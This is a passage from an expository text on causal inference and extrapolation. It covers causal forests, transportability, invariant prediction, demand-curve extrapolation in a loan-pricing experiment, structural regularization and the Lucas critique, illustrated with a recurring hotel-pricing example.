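An average effect doesn't show who benefits most from a treatment. A causal tree divides the cases into small groups, called leaves, according to their background variables, and estimates the effect in each leaf as the average outcome of the treated cases minus that of the untreated. A causal forest averages the estimates of many such trees, each grown on a random subset of the data. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, require the trees to be "honest", which means that different cases are used to choose the splits and to estimate the effects. Otherwise, a split that grouped together treated cases that did well by chance would also exaggerate the benefit for that group.

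Wager and Athey prove that a causal forest's estimates approach the true effects as the sample grows, and that its confidence intervals are valid, if there is no unmeasured confounding, the treatment groups overlap, average outcomes vary smoothly, and the trees are grown by suitable rules. Such theory matters more here than in ordinary prediction because no test set contains both potential outcomes for the same patient.

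A later version described by Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, combines the forest with the residual method. It computes the residuals first and then runs a separate regression for each point x:

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) D̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σ αᵢ(x) D̃ᵢ²

The weight αᵢ(x) reflects how often case i falls in the same leaf as x. Athey and Wager applied this method to simulated data modelled on an American study of 10,391 pupils in 76 schools, in which some pupils were taught that intelligence can grow. The average effect on achievement was clearly positive. The estimated effects varied from pupil to pupil, but two tests gave no significant evidence that the variation was real.

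Policymakers can use differences in effects to decide whom to treat. Anthony Strittmatter's survey *Machine learning for causal inference in economics* (IZA World of Labor) describes a study of cash transfers in Kenya that used causal forests to compare ways of choosing recipients. Giving the money to those predicted to gain most led to significantly better outcomes than giving it to the poorest.

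Estimates for individuals are less reliable than averages, even in ideal conditions. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, study randomised treatments that have the same effect on everyone. A standard tree then splits on chance fluctuations and often separates a few cases at the edge of a group. The estimates for those cases are so noisy that the tree's largest error can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, while its average error stays small. Honest trees, which use separate data to choose splits and estimate effects, have the same weakness. Proofs that causal forests work typically assume that every split leaves a minimum share of cases on each side, which the standard algorithm doesn't guarantee. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) reports that honesty can also reduce accuracy when effects are complicated,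 because flexible trees that use all the data for both steps may track differences in effects better.

### Missing confounders and missing overlap

No estimator can adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded. If the hotel had not recorded the type of night, the residual method would still give the raw difference of +11 points, no matter how many records it had. Strittmatter gives the example of estimating the return to education. Able people study longer and would earn more anyway, so without a good measure of ability in the data, double machine learning overstates the return, as older methods do.

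Adjusting for every available variable can introduce bias. A study of the effect of job training on employment, for example, should not adjust for current earnings, because training and employment both affect earnings. Among people with equal earnings, those without training will tend to have other advantages, such as experience, which distorts the comparison. Double machine learning may be especially vulnerable to this problem because such variables are often excellent predictors. In an American study of the gender wage gap, adding marital status to 50 other variables made the estimated gap 10 percent larger. Marital status may itself depend on women's decisions about work, so deciding whether to include it requires an assumption about what causes what.

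A lack of overlap can be easier to miss. Suppose the software charged the high price on every busy night. The model would then predict the price perfectly on those nights, so their price residuals would be zero and they would contribute nothing to θ̂. The regression would still return −10, but it would be using only the quiet nights. We could apply that estimate to busy nights only by assuming that θ is the same on all nights.

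### Carrying an effect to another population

An effect measured correctly in one place may not hold in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if experimental results from one population and observational data from a second are enough to determine the effect in the second. They complain that researchers list threats to generalisation but seldom state the assumptions that would justify it.

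An analyst can state assumptions about how two populations differ by using a selection diagram. This is a causal diagram with an extra marker, S, pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. If a variable has no marker, the analyst assumes that its mechanism is the same in both.

Suppose that an experiment finds that the high price lowers occupancy by 4 points on busy nights and 16 on quiet ones. At a hotel with equal numbers of each, the average loss is 10 points. A sister hotel by the airport is busy on 80 percent of nights. If the hotels differ only in this respect, the expected loss there is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4 points. In general, with an asterisk for the new population,

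P*(y | do(d)) = Σ P(y | do(d), x) · P*(x)

The new hotel supplies only the frequencies of x, and the effect within each type of night comes from the experiment. Flexible models can estimate both when x consists of many variables.

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) includes cases where populations differ in ways that make reweighting wrong. If demand is the same at both hotels but the airport manager labels more nights "busy", the right answer is still 10 points, although the records look the same as before. If the hotels differ in how the price affects an intermediate variable, such as the share of guests who book through an agent, the analyst needs to know how that share varies with price at the new hotel. The correct formula therefore depends on why the populations differ, which the analyst cannot learn from the frequencies alone.

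By Pearl's criterion, an effect is transportable exactly when the do-calculus can rewrite it so that S appears only in terms without a do. Passive data can then supply everything specific to the new population. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a graphical test for transportability in any selection diagram.

Few researchers have so far used these methods on practical questions. In *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations*, Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025) searched five databases and found 64 studies that carried an estimated effect over to a different population. Of these, 44 mainly introduced new methods. Sixteen of the other 20 started from trials run at several sites. In nine of the 20, the researchers had complete treatment and outcome data for the new population,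 so they could compare the forecast with what happened there. Another nine had no such data. Overlap is a difficulty here too. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* warns that trial eligibility rules often exclude a substantial share of the patients doctors see in the clinic.

### Learning from differences between environments

Differences between populations can also help to find causes. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a method in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction* (2016). Suppose several hotels record prices, local events, restaurant takings and occupancy. Takings predict occupancy well because full hotels sell more dinners, but the relationship varies with the quality of the restaurant. The method tests whether each subset of the predictors has the same relationship with the outcome in all environments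 (here, the hotels), and keeps only the predictors found in every subset that passes.

The method assumes that the mechanism producing the outcome from its causes is the same in every environment, and it doesn't require the analyst to draw a causal diagram. In the basic linear version, if there are no hidden confounders and the environment doesn't directly affect the outcome, there is at least a 95 percent chance that all the predictors the method keeps are true causes. If the environments differ too little, many subsets of predictors pass the method's test, and it may keep no predictors at all.

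Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and colleagues adapted this idea to neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They train a network to find features for which the same final predictor is best in every training environment. In their main test, a handwritten digit's colour predicted its label better than its shape did in the training images, but the link between colour and label was reversed in the test images. An ordinary network labelled 17 percent of the test images correctly, while theirs labelled 67 percent correctly.

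Later results were less encouraging. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many methods for coping with new environments and found that none clearly beat carefully tuned ordinary training on standard image collections. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that even in a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimization can rely on unstable features unless there are more training environments than such features. In nonlinear settings, a network can look almost perfectly invariant during training and still fail as an ordinarily trained one would when conditions change enough. Besides sharing a mechanism, the training environments must therefore vary in ways that expose the unstable features.

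### The dispute over causal languages

For the hotel, researchers can write the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in three ways. In potential outcomes, it is (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D | X. In a causal diagram, X has arrows to D and Y, D has an arrow to Y, and no double-headed arrow joins any of them. In structural equations, each variable has its own equation, and the unobserved factors are independent of one another. All three lead to the same formula and to −10. Wang and colleagues show how to translate between these versions and that they differ in strength. The potential-outcomes condition concerns only the effect of D on Y, whereas independence among all the unobserved factors in a system of equations identifies the effect of every intervention in it.

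Pearl objects to potential outcomes mainly because hardly anyone can judge directly whether a treatment is independent of two hypothetical outcomes given a list of variables. A diagram breaks this judgement into smaller ones about what affects what. The analyst can then work out which variables to adjust for and which to leave alone, such as earnings in the job-training example. Some diagrams also imply independences that the data can refute.

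In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2020), Guido Imbens, an economist who works with potential outcomes, replied that diagrams can clarify problems with many variables. But he sees few convincing applications of them in economics, where researchers tend to rely on a simple design such as an experiment or an instrument. Many of the assumptions economists do use concern shape, for instance that demand falls as price rises, or that an instrument that moves some people into treatment moves no one out of it. Standard diagrams don't represent these assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that when the do-calculus cannot identify an effect, assumptions such as linearity or monotonicity may still identify it. In *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019), Athey and Imbens want machine learning to exploit such restrictions from economic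 theory.

Heckman and Pinto find both potential outcomes and causal diagrams incomplete. They argue that potential outcomes describe the results of treatment without modelling how people choose it, or the unobserved factors that affect both the choice and the result. Diagrams can include unobserved factors, but Heckman and Pinto argue that the do-calculus needs special rules outside ordinary probability theory and cannot use the restrictions on functional form that many economic models depend on. In their own econometric causal model, they write out the equations, including those for people's choices, and represent an intervention as a separate hypothetical model in which the treatment varies independently of its usual causes. This requires more assumptions than Imbens would need to evaluate a past programme. Heckman and Pinto accept them because they also want to forecast programmes that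 do not yet exist, and to do that the analyst has to say how people would choose.

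## Why does data on tried policies not settle an untried one?

Randomising a treatment removes confounding, but only among the treatments tested. An experiment with three prices measures demand at those three prices. Forecasting demand at a fourth also requires a rule relating demand at one price to demand at another, and every flexible model includes such a rule, whether or not the analyst chose it.

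### Forty thousand loan offers

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, illustrate the problem with data from a South African lender that advertised short-term loans by post. The lender randomised the interest rate, the advertising content and the reply deadline, in an experiment that Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues report in *What's Advertising Content Worth?*. Farrell and colleagues analyse the 40,507 high-risk customers, whose offers covered 46 different rates and averaged 8.4 percent. Just under 6 percent of them (2,371) applied. The question is which rate would bring in the most revenue.

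This looks like an easy problem, with one input, a yes-or-no outcome and no confounding. But there are only about 880 customers per rate, so each raw application rate has a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, and the analyst needs a curve to smooth out the noise. Farrell and colleagues fit three kinds:

- **A random forest.** With the software's default settings it follows the noise, so they also fit a smoother version by limiting the depth of the trees.
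- **A neural network.** One version has three hidden layers, and a smaller one has two layers of ten units each.
- **A logit demand curve**, the standard economic model of a yes-or-no choice. A customer applies if the loan's value to them, θ₁ + θ₂r plus a random personal term, is above zero. This gives P(apply | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ + θ₂r))), where r is the interest rate.

Over the range of rates in the data, the smoother forest, both networks and the logit all give plausible demand curves. Farrell and colleagues extend the curves to rates of up to 200 percent and multiply demand by the rate to get revenue, ignoring costs. The forest's demand stays flat, so its revenue rises with the rate without limit and the best rate is infinite. The smaller network nearly matches the logit within the data but gives very different demand and revenue curves beyond it. Only the logit's revenue curve gives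 a usable best rate.

A forest would give an infinite rate for any sample, so sampling error does not explain the result. Nobody would charge that rate, but as Farrell and colleagues point out, anyone who rejects it is already using economics. Rejecting the default forest by eye also uses economics, because it requires a prior belief that demand is smooth and falls as the price rises.

A lender willing to choose among the 46 rates already tried would not need structural assumptions. With enough offers at each rate, it could compare the average revenues directly.

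### How each kind of model extrapolates

Suppose a hotel sets its price at random to $100, $125 or $150 over so many nights that chance hardly affects the results, and finds occupancies of 90, 85 and 80 percent. All four models in the table reproduce these occupancies.

| Model | Occupancy at $275 | Revenue per room at $275 | Best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80% | $220 | No limit |
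| Kernel regression (narrow Gaussian kernel) | 85% | $234 | No limit |
| Straight line | 55% | $151 | $275 |
| Neural network with a bend at $150 | 30% | $83 | $175 |

The last two models agree at every price from $100 to $150, not just at the three tried. If the hotel follows the straight line and charges $275 but the bent curve is correct, it will earn $83 per room, when it could have earned $120 by staying at $150. If it follows the bent curve and charges $175 but the straight line is correct, it will earn $131 per room, when it could have earned $151 by charging $275.

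The forest's predictions are flat above $150 because each tree assigns one constant value to each group of similar cases, and any higher price falls into the same group as $150. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) note in *Engression* that this can be an advantage in ordinary prediction, because the forecasts never leave the range of observed outcomes. For setting a price, however, a flat prediction amounts to assuming that raising the price above $150 would lose no guests.

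The bent curve is a small neural network:

occupancy = 110 − 0.2p − 0.2 · max(0, p − 150)

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is the most common building block of such networks. Here the ReLU is zero at every price tried, so its coefficient has no effect on the fit. Changing the coefficient from −0.2 to +0.2 would make demand flat above $150 without changing the training loss. Gradient descent wouldn't correct the coefficient, because the gradient with respect to it is also zero. The forecast for $275 would depend on the random numbers that training started from.

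Further out, a ReLU network's output approaches a straight line along any straight path away from the origin, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Their proof covers very wide two-layer networks under an idealised form of training. In experiments with other depths and widths, the outputs became almost exactly linear a short distance outside the training data. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated even linear functions poorly when the training data didn't extend in every direction from the origin, for example because one input never varied.

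Other building blocks extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network of squaring units could extend a quadratic function correctly, but a four-layer one could not, because the additional layers produce higher powers. They also studied graph neural networks, which operate on networks of linked objects and can sometimes solve problems such as finding shortest paths on larger networks than they trained on. Xu and colleagues conclude that this works when the designer has built the task's nonlinear steps into the architecture or the inputs. Within the range of the training data, the designer does not need to build those steps in, because the network can approximate them.

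Kernel methods predict from the training cases most similar to the new one. With the popular Gaussian kernel, similarity falls toward zero as the new case gets farther from the training data, so the forecast returns to a baseline, usually the average outcome. That is why the table shows 85 percent, more guests than at $150. Xu and colleagues' proof treats a wide ReLU network as kernel regression with a different kernel, whose forecasts extend in straight lines instead of returning to a baseline.

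All these rules are structural assumptions about the shape of demand, although software manuals rarely present them that way. A flexible model therefore produces a prediction for an untried price, but provides no reason to trust it.

### The logit curve is an assumption too

The logit's predictions outside the data also come from its formula. A rough calculation shows how much this matters for the loans. Farrell and colleagues report that in a simple model of these customers, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate lowers the application rate by about 0.25 percentage points. The calculation assumes that 5.85 percent of customers apply at the average interest rate of 8.4 percent, and it compares three demand curves with that level and slope at that rate. All three are standard in economics and show demand falling as the interest rate rises.

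| Demand curve | Applications at a 6% rate | Applications at an 11% rate | Rate with the highest revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6.5% | 5.2% | 16% |
| Logit | 6.5% | 5.2% | 23% |
| Constant elasticity | 6.6% | 5.3% | No limit |

Between rates of 6 and 11 percent, the curves differ by at most about 0.15 points, which is less than the standard error of an application rate measured on half the sample. Yet the best rate is 16 percent on one curve and 23 percent on another. The third curve, like the forest, has no best rate. On that curve, every 1 percent increase in the interest rate (from 10 to 10.1 percent, for example) reduces applications by about 0.36 percent, so revenue keeps rising.

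The logit did better than the forest because its shape is more plausible at high rates, not simply because it is an economic model. The constant-elasticity curve is also an economic model, and it would have led an analyst to an absurd recommendation. A less extreme error would be harder to notice, because a wrong curve with a finite optimum looks as orderly as the right one. Farrell and colleagues accept that misspecification is a potential concern, and add that structure is "not typically diagnosed with the data" and comes from economic theory. But theory seldom singles out one curve. The logit's exact form depends on the distribution assumed for the random personal term, and economists often choose that distribution for convenience.

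### What weaker assumptions can deliver

An analyst who doesn't trust any particular curve can assume less. Shen and Meinshausen measure how much an assumption leaves open by the largest possible gap, at a distance δ outside the range of the data, between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree everywhere within that range. For linear functions, the gap is zero. If the function can change by at most L per unit, the gap is 2Lδ, because one function may rise at rate L while the other falls at rate L. If the function only has to be monotone (always rising or always falling), the gap has no limit.

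In the hotel, occupancy can't fall below zero or exceed 100 percent, which keeps the ranges finite. These are the forecasts for a price of $200:

| Assumption | Occupancy at $200 | Revenue per room |
|---|---|---|
| Demand falls as price rises | 0–80% | $0–160 |
| Each dollar changes occupancy by at most 0.4 points | 60–100% | $120–200 |
| Both of the above | 60–80% | $120–160 |
| Demand falls, at least as steeply as before (concave) | 0–70% | $0–140 |
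| Demand is a straight line | 70% | $140 |

The first two assumptions together are enough to justify a price rise. At $175, occupancy would be at least 70 percent and revenue at least $122.50, which is more than the $120 at $150. The hotel can make this change without knowing the best price, but it needs the limit of 0.4 points per dollar, which has to come from somewhere other than the three prices tried.

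If demand is concave, the straight line is an upper bound on it. This rules out an infinite price and shows that no price above $400 can beat $150. But concavity gives no useful lower bound, so it can't show that any increase would pay. The assumption may also be false. A logit curve flattens out as the price rises whenever fewer than half of customers buy, so assuming concave demand for the loans rules out the logit. Demand that flattens out is convex, which makes the straight line a lower bound. A convex curve may still have no best price, as the constant-elasticity example shows.

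Shen and Meinshausen's own method, engression, gets more out of a monotone curve by using the variation in outcomes at each price as well as their average. It depends on where the noise enters:

Y = g(X) + η (noise added after the curve)

Y = g(X + η) (noise added before the curve)

The second equation would hold for the hotel if guests respond to the full cost of a stay, and unrecorded extras such as parking make that cost up to $30 higher or lower on different nights. Some nights priced at $150 then cost guests $180. If demand always falls as cost rises, these nights have the lowest occupancy of all those priced at $150, and they show the height of the curve at $180. Under the first equation, all nights priced at $150 show only the height of the curve at $150.

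Engression trains a neural network that takes X and a random input ε and generates possible outcomes. Training minimises

E|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ E|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are separate random draws. The first part measures how far the generated outcomes are from the real ones. Minimising it alone would give only the median, so the second part rewards variety, and the two together are smallest when the generated distribution is the true one. Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the noise enters before a strictly monotone, curved function, and under some technical conditions, unlimited data reveal the function as far as the noise reaches beyond the last observation. In the hotel, this would be $180. Noisier data would extend the reach.

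Beyond that point, the uncertainty grows as it does for other methods. If the noise enters after the curve is applied, the guarantee no longer holds. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic relationship observed at only two values of X, and find that engression then fits a nearly straight line, which is wrong but stable.

They also ran 590 tests of the method on real data from fields such as climate science and public health, training on one part of a variable's range and predicting the rest. Engression's squared error exceeded the best method's by more than 10 percent in 28 percent of the tests. The same was true in 54 percent of tests for linear regression, 56 percent for ordinary neural networks and 83 percent for a type of random forest. Linear models often came second, perhaps because many of these relationships were close to straight outside the training range.

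Engression would not help with the loans. Each customer either applies or doesn't, so the probability of applying at a given rate determines the whole distribution of outcomes at that rate. That probability is also the average outcome, so the distribution adds no information that could help predict what happens at higher rates.

### Building the demand curve into the network

Farrell and colleagues' remedy is to choose an economic model and let the network learn only what the model leaves open. An ordinary network would take the interest rate and the customer's characteristics x as inputs together. In theirs, the characteristics pass through the hidden layers alone. The next layer outputs the parameters θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), and a final layer combines them with the rate:

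P(apply | x, r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁(x) + θ₂(x) · r)))

The network is trained in the usual way, with the prediction error passing back through the logit formula to the parameters and then to the hidden layers. Customers' keenness to borrow and sensitivity to the rate can vary in any pattern, but each customer's response to the rate is a logit curve. Because the network doesn't have to learn the shape of that response, the accuracy that Farrell and colleagues prove depends only on the number of characteristics and how smoothly the parameters vary with them. The same design works for many other economic models, provided the analyst can write them as a loss for each observation.

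For the loans, they used a small network with two hidden layers of ten units. Its inputs were eight customer characteristics and eleven features of the advertising, which they allowed to affect θ₁ but not θ₂. On average, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate lowered the application rate by 0.26 points, close to the 0.29 in the original study. The effect varied considerably between customers.

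To find the best rate for each customer, Farrell and colleagues also had to model defaults and the lender's alternative use of the money. Only 280 customers had defaulted, too few to show how the risk varied with customers' characteristics, so the default model uses the same two parameters for everyone. Using double machine learning, they estimate that the personalised best rates average 14.26 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13.26 to 15.26. Expected profit is about five cents for each dollar offered.

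That interval reflects the uncertainty in estimating θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), but it assumes that the logit curve and the default model are correct. In the rough calculation above, swapping one curve for another moved the best rate by seven points. The average best rate is also well above the average rate offered, so the result depends heavily on the part of the curve for which there is less evidence. The result also assumes that customers would respond to rates in the same way once the lender began to personalise them.

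Farrell and colleagues suggest that their theory could support a test of the built-in model against a fully flexible one. Such a test could expose a wrong curve at the rates offered but not at higher ones. They leave shape restrictions, such as requiring every customer's demand to fall as price rises, for future work.

### Using theory to steer a flexible fit

Mao and Zheng (2020), in *Structural Regularization*, give theory a weaker role. They assume that the economic model is probably wrong but still informative, and use it to pull a flexible model towards sensible behaviour outside the data. First they fit the economic model and use it to simulate outcomes over the whole range of interest, including untried policies. They then fit the flexible model g to the simulated data, which gives it a set of "theoretical" coefficients θᴹ. Finally, they fit g to the real data while penalising departures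 from those coefficients:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ; θ))² + λ · distance(θ, θᴹ)

If λ is zero, theory has no influence. As λ grows, the fit approaches the economic model.

Mao and Zheng's first example is a simulated demand curve. A quadratic fits the data well but predicts badly outside the observed price range. An economic model that overstates how readily consumers switch to other goods fits poorly everywhere. When Mao and Zheng use this wrong model to regularise a fifth-degree polynomial, the polynomial fits much better than the quadratic outside the observed range, and better than the economic model both inside and outside it. The economic model helps despite its error because it still describes consumers who get the most they can from a fixed budget.

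Larger simulations gave mixed results. In one set, models predicted winning bids in auctions with up to 50 bidders after training on auctions with 5 to 30. In the other, they predicted how many firms would operate in a market as profits rose beyond past levels. The table gives the mean squared error outside the training range, averaged over 100 runs.

| Simulation | Error in the economic model | Flexible model alone | Economic model alone | Combined |
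|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | None | 118.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Auctions | Wrong distribution of bidders' valuations | 595.4 | 160.6 | 12.9 |
| Auctions | Bidders bid more than the model implies | 18.6 | 98.1 | 817.8 |
| Firms | None | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Firms | Firms expect profits to stay as they are | 0.737 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| Firms | Firms ignore future profits | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.109 |

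Mao and Zheng's figures show that in the auctions the combined method has a much lower error outside the training range than the flexible model in the first two cases but not the third, although they write that it does in all three. Of the four simulations with a wrong economic model, the combined method was the best of the three methods in two and the worst in the other two. In the two where it was worst, its predictions were close to the truth on average over the 100 runs but varied greatly from run to run, so an analyst with a single data set could get a prediction far from the truth.

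Unlike the coefficients in Farrell and colleagues' network, those of the combined model no longer stand for preferences or technology, so an analyst can't use them to work out how much better or worse off a policy would leave people.

Choosing λ is difficult for the same reason extrapolation is. Researchers usually pick the value that predicts best on held-out cases, but those cases come from the range where the flexible model already does well. Mao and Zheng add a "forward" version that always includes the cases nearest the new policy in the held-out set. To forecast auctions with 50 bidders, for example, it would test each λ on the largest auctions in the data. This favors a theory that holds up near the edge of the data, but the largest auction in the training data still has only 30 bidders.

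## Why can a stable pattern break when the policy rule changes?

A pattern can fail even at prices the hotel has already charged. Suppose the hotel cuts its price on the afternoon before a stay, on thirty random, unannounced nights. The cut fills an average of twelve rooms a night that would have stood empty. The hotel then makes the cut every night. As in the earlier example, guests learn to book late, and the gain shrinks or becomes a loss. The experiment had no confounding, and the hotel had already tried the discounted price, but the new pricing rule changed what guests expected.

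Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who raised it in 1976 as an objection to the large forecasting models that governments then used, though the idea is older.

### Which relationships survive a change?

In a 1938 memorandum on early statistical models of whole economies, the economist Ragnar Frisch asked which of their equations would still hold if some other part of the economy changed. He called those equations autonomous. Trygve Haavelmo gave the standard illustration in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relationship between the position of the accelerator and the car's top speed. That relationship is enough to drive the car on that road, but it may fail if any working part of the car changes.

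Jacob Marschak asked in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953) when a decision-maker can do without knowing the mechanism. A firm whose tax rate never changes can find its most profitable output by comparing past profits at different outputs. If the tax is about to change for the first time, the firm also has to know how demand, costs and the tax each affect its profits. Leonid Hurwicz added in 1962 that an equation is structural only with respect to a particular set of changes. Haavelmo's relationship between a car's accelerator and its speed, for example, would still hold with a new driver but not with a different engine.

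Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* credits Marschak, among others, with anticipating its argument. The forecasting models of the time had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y describes the economy, x is policy, ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of coefficients that economists estimated from past data. To compare policies, they changed x and kept θ fixed. Lucas wrote that such simulations can, "in principle, provide no useful information" about the effects of alternative policies. The coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. If λ stands for the rule by which the government sets policy, and η for random departures from it, the economy follows

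xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

A new rule changes the course of policy, which the old models could represent. It also changes θ, which they could not.

### A slope that depends on the rule

Suppose that x is a tax rebate, measured as a deviation from its usual level, and that people's spending y depends only on the rebate they expect next year:

yₜ = 2 · E[xₜ₊₁]

The government's rule is xₜ = 0.9 · xₜ₋₁ + shock, so people who know the rule expect next year's rebate to be nine-tenths of this year's. In the data, y = 1.8x exactly. Any competent model will find this slope, and the slope will hold perfectly in held-out years.

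Now the government announces that only a fifth of each rebate will carry over, so the 0.9 becomes 0.2. People expect 0.2x next year and spend 0.4x. When x is 10, the fitted model still predicts spending of 18, but people spend 4. In Lucas's notation, λ is the share that carries over, and the spending coefficient is θ(λ) = 2λ.

A modeller who assumes that people look ahead and know the rule can get the right answer from the old data alone. The history of x gives 0.9 and the relationship between x and y gives 1.8, so the structural parameter is 1.8 / 0.9 = 2. Multiplying it by the new rule's 0.2 gives a slope of 0.4. The 1.8 is a reduced-form coefficient, which mixes the structural parameter with the government's old rule. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a way to make this kind of correction in existing forecasting models and applies it to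 two models of the American economy.

The calculation also depends on people knowing about the change. If the government switches to 0.2 without telling anyone, people may keep expecting 0.9 for some time, and the fitted model will be right until they learn. Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of a new rule only if the people affected understood it as well as the forecasters did. He also thought no conceivable model, including a structural one, could forecast the effects of a series of unannounced, ad hoc decisions.

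### The Phillips curve and the tax credit

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. The forecasting models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas describes an economy in which the data show such a trade-off but the government can't exploit it.

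Sellers in this economy see the price of their own product at once, but not the general level of prices. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown, which would be a reason to produce more, or whether all prices have gone up. They make the best guess they can, and attribute to their own market a share

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any unexpected rise. Here τ² is the variance of prices between markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what sellers expected. If β measures how strongly sellers respond to a rise that they think is confined to their own market, then

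output above trend = θβ · (inflation − expected inflation)

As an invented example, suppose that θβ is 0.5 and that inflation varies around 2 percent. In a year with 6 percent inflation, output is 2 percent above trend. A model fitted to records with this steady slope predicts that 6 percent inflation every year will keep output 2 percent above trend. Once sellers expect 6 percent, however, output returns to trend. The slope may change too. If σ² equaled τ² and the new policy triples σ², θ falls from one half to one quarter, because sellers now attribute most price rises to general inflation.

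A change in expectations can also make a policy more powerful than the old data suggest. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit for buying equipment affects investment, on the assumption that firms regard every change in the credit as permanent. A temporary credit gives firms a further reason to invest now, before it ends. In Lucas's model, introducing the credit raises the capital that firms want in proportion to

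1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the cost of capital, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, q is the chance that a credit will start next year if there is none now, and p is the chance that an existing one will continue. Lucas set r at 0.14 and δ at 0.15. A credit that nobody expected and that will last forever (q = 0, p = 1) gives 0.29. One that appears every five years or so and lasts a year (q = 0.2, p = 0) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if they took longer.

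Lucas nonetheless praised the models' short-term forecasting record. He attributed it to forecasters, who often re-estimated the equations and shifted the forecasts to compensate when recent errors all ran in the same direction. A model updated this way can predict the next quarter well and still be useless for comparing policy rules. The same is true of a machine-learning model that a firm retrains every night.

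### Why one regime cannot tell theories apart

The modeller who divided 1.8 by 0.9 had to assume that people look ahead. Another might assume that people spend 1.8 times this year's rebate out of habit, whatever they expect next year. A third might think both motives play a part. All three theories fit the old data perfectly.

| Theory of spending | Slope under the old rule | Slope under the new rule | Prediction at x = 10 under the new rule |
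|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · E[next year's rebate] | 1.8 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1 · E[next year's rebate] + 0.9 · this year's | 1.8 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1.8 · this year's rebate | 1.8 | 1.8 | 18 |

Infinitely many such theories exist, since any weights a and b with 0.9a + b = 1.8 give the same records. Thomas Sargent showed in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1976) that this problem affected the main dispute of the time. Under a single policy regime, a theory in which predictable monetary policy can affect unemployment may fit the data as well as a theory in which it cannot. Their predictions differ only when the regime changes.

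Data from many regimes could therefore replace the assumption about expectations. If the slope was 1.8 in a country where the carry-over was 0.9, 1.0 where it was 0.5 and 0.4 where it was 0.2, a flexible model with the carry-over among its inputs could learn that the slope is twice the carry-over, without a theory of why. This works only if people in each country understood their rule and the countries didn't differ in other ways that affect the slope. A national economy goes through only a few regimes in a century, but an online marketplace could try dozens in a year. Researchers have begun to test transformers, the networks behind language models, on simulated regime changes, and some economists have proposed ways to forecast the effects of new rules that they describe as robust to the critique.

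A new rule is in one sense a case of missing support, because the old records contain only one value of λ. But the usual check, which compares the new values of x with the old ones, would not reveal it. If the shocks to the rebate have a standard deviation of 5, the rebate has a standard deviation of about 11.5 under the old rule and 5.1 under the new one, so nearly all the new values lie well within the old data. There is no confounding either, since under the old rule an extra one-unit shock to the rebate does raise spending by 1.8.

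For the hotel, each problem can occur alone:

| What the hotel knows | What it wants to know | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Past prices followed demand, which nobody recorded | The effect of charging $125 instead of $100 on one ordinary night | Confounding |
| Occupancy at random prices from $100 to $150 | Occupancy on a single night at $200 | No support |
| The effect of unannounced, random last-minute cuts | The effect of a cut every night | Guests' expectations change |

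Randomisation removes the first problem, and a wider range of prices removes the second. To solve the third problem by experiment, the hotel would have to randomise the rule itself, for example by adopting nightly cuts at some branches and keeping them long enough for guests to notice.

### Has the critique mattered in practice?

Few economists dispute Lucas's logic, but many have asked how large the effect is. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how Keynesian economists responded this way in the 1970s and 1980s, dismissing the critique as a general principle with no relevance for practical modelling.

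In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) searched a large citation index for every article that cited Lucas and found "virtually no evidence" in support of the critique. They also test whether an equation's coefficients stay the same when the process generating the policy variable changes, which econometricians call super exogeneity. In the rebate example, a slope that stayed at 1.8 after the carry-over fell to 0.2 would show that people had not been responding to expected rebates. Ericsson and Irons report this stability for British money demand and cite many other studies with similar results.

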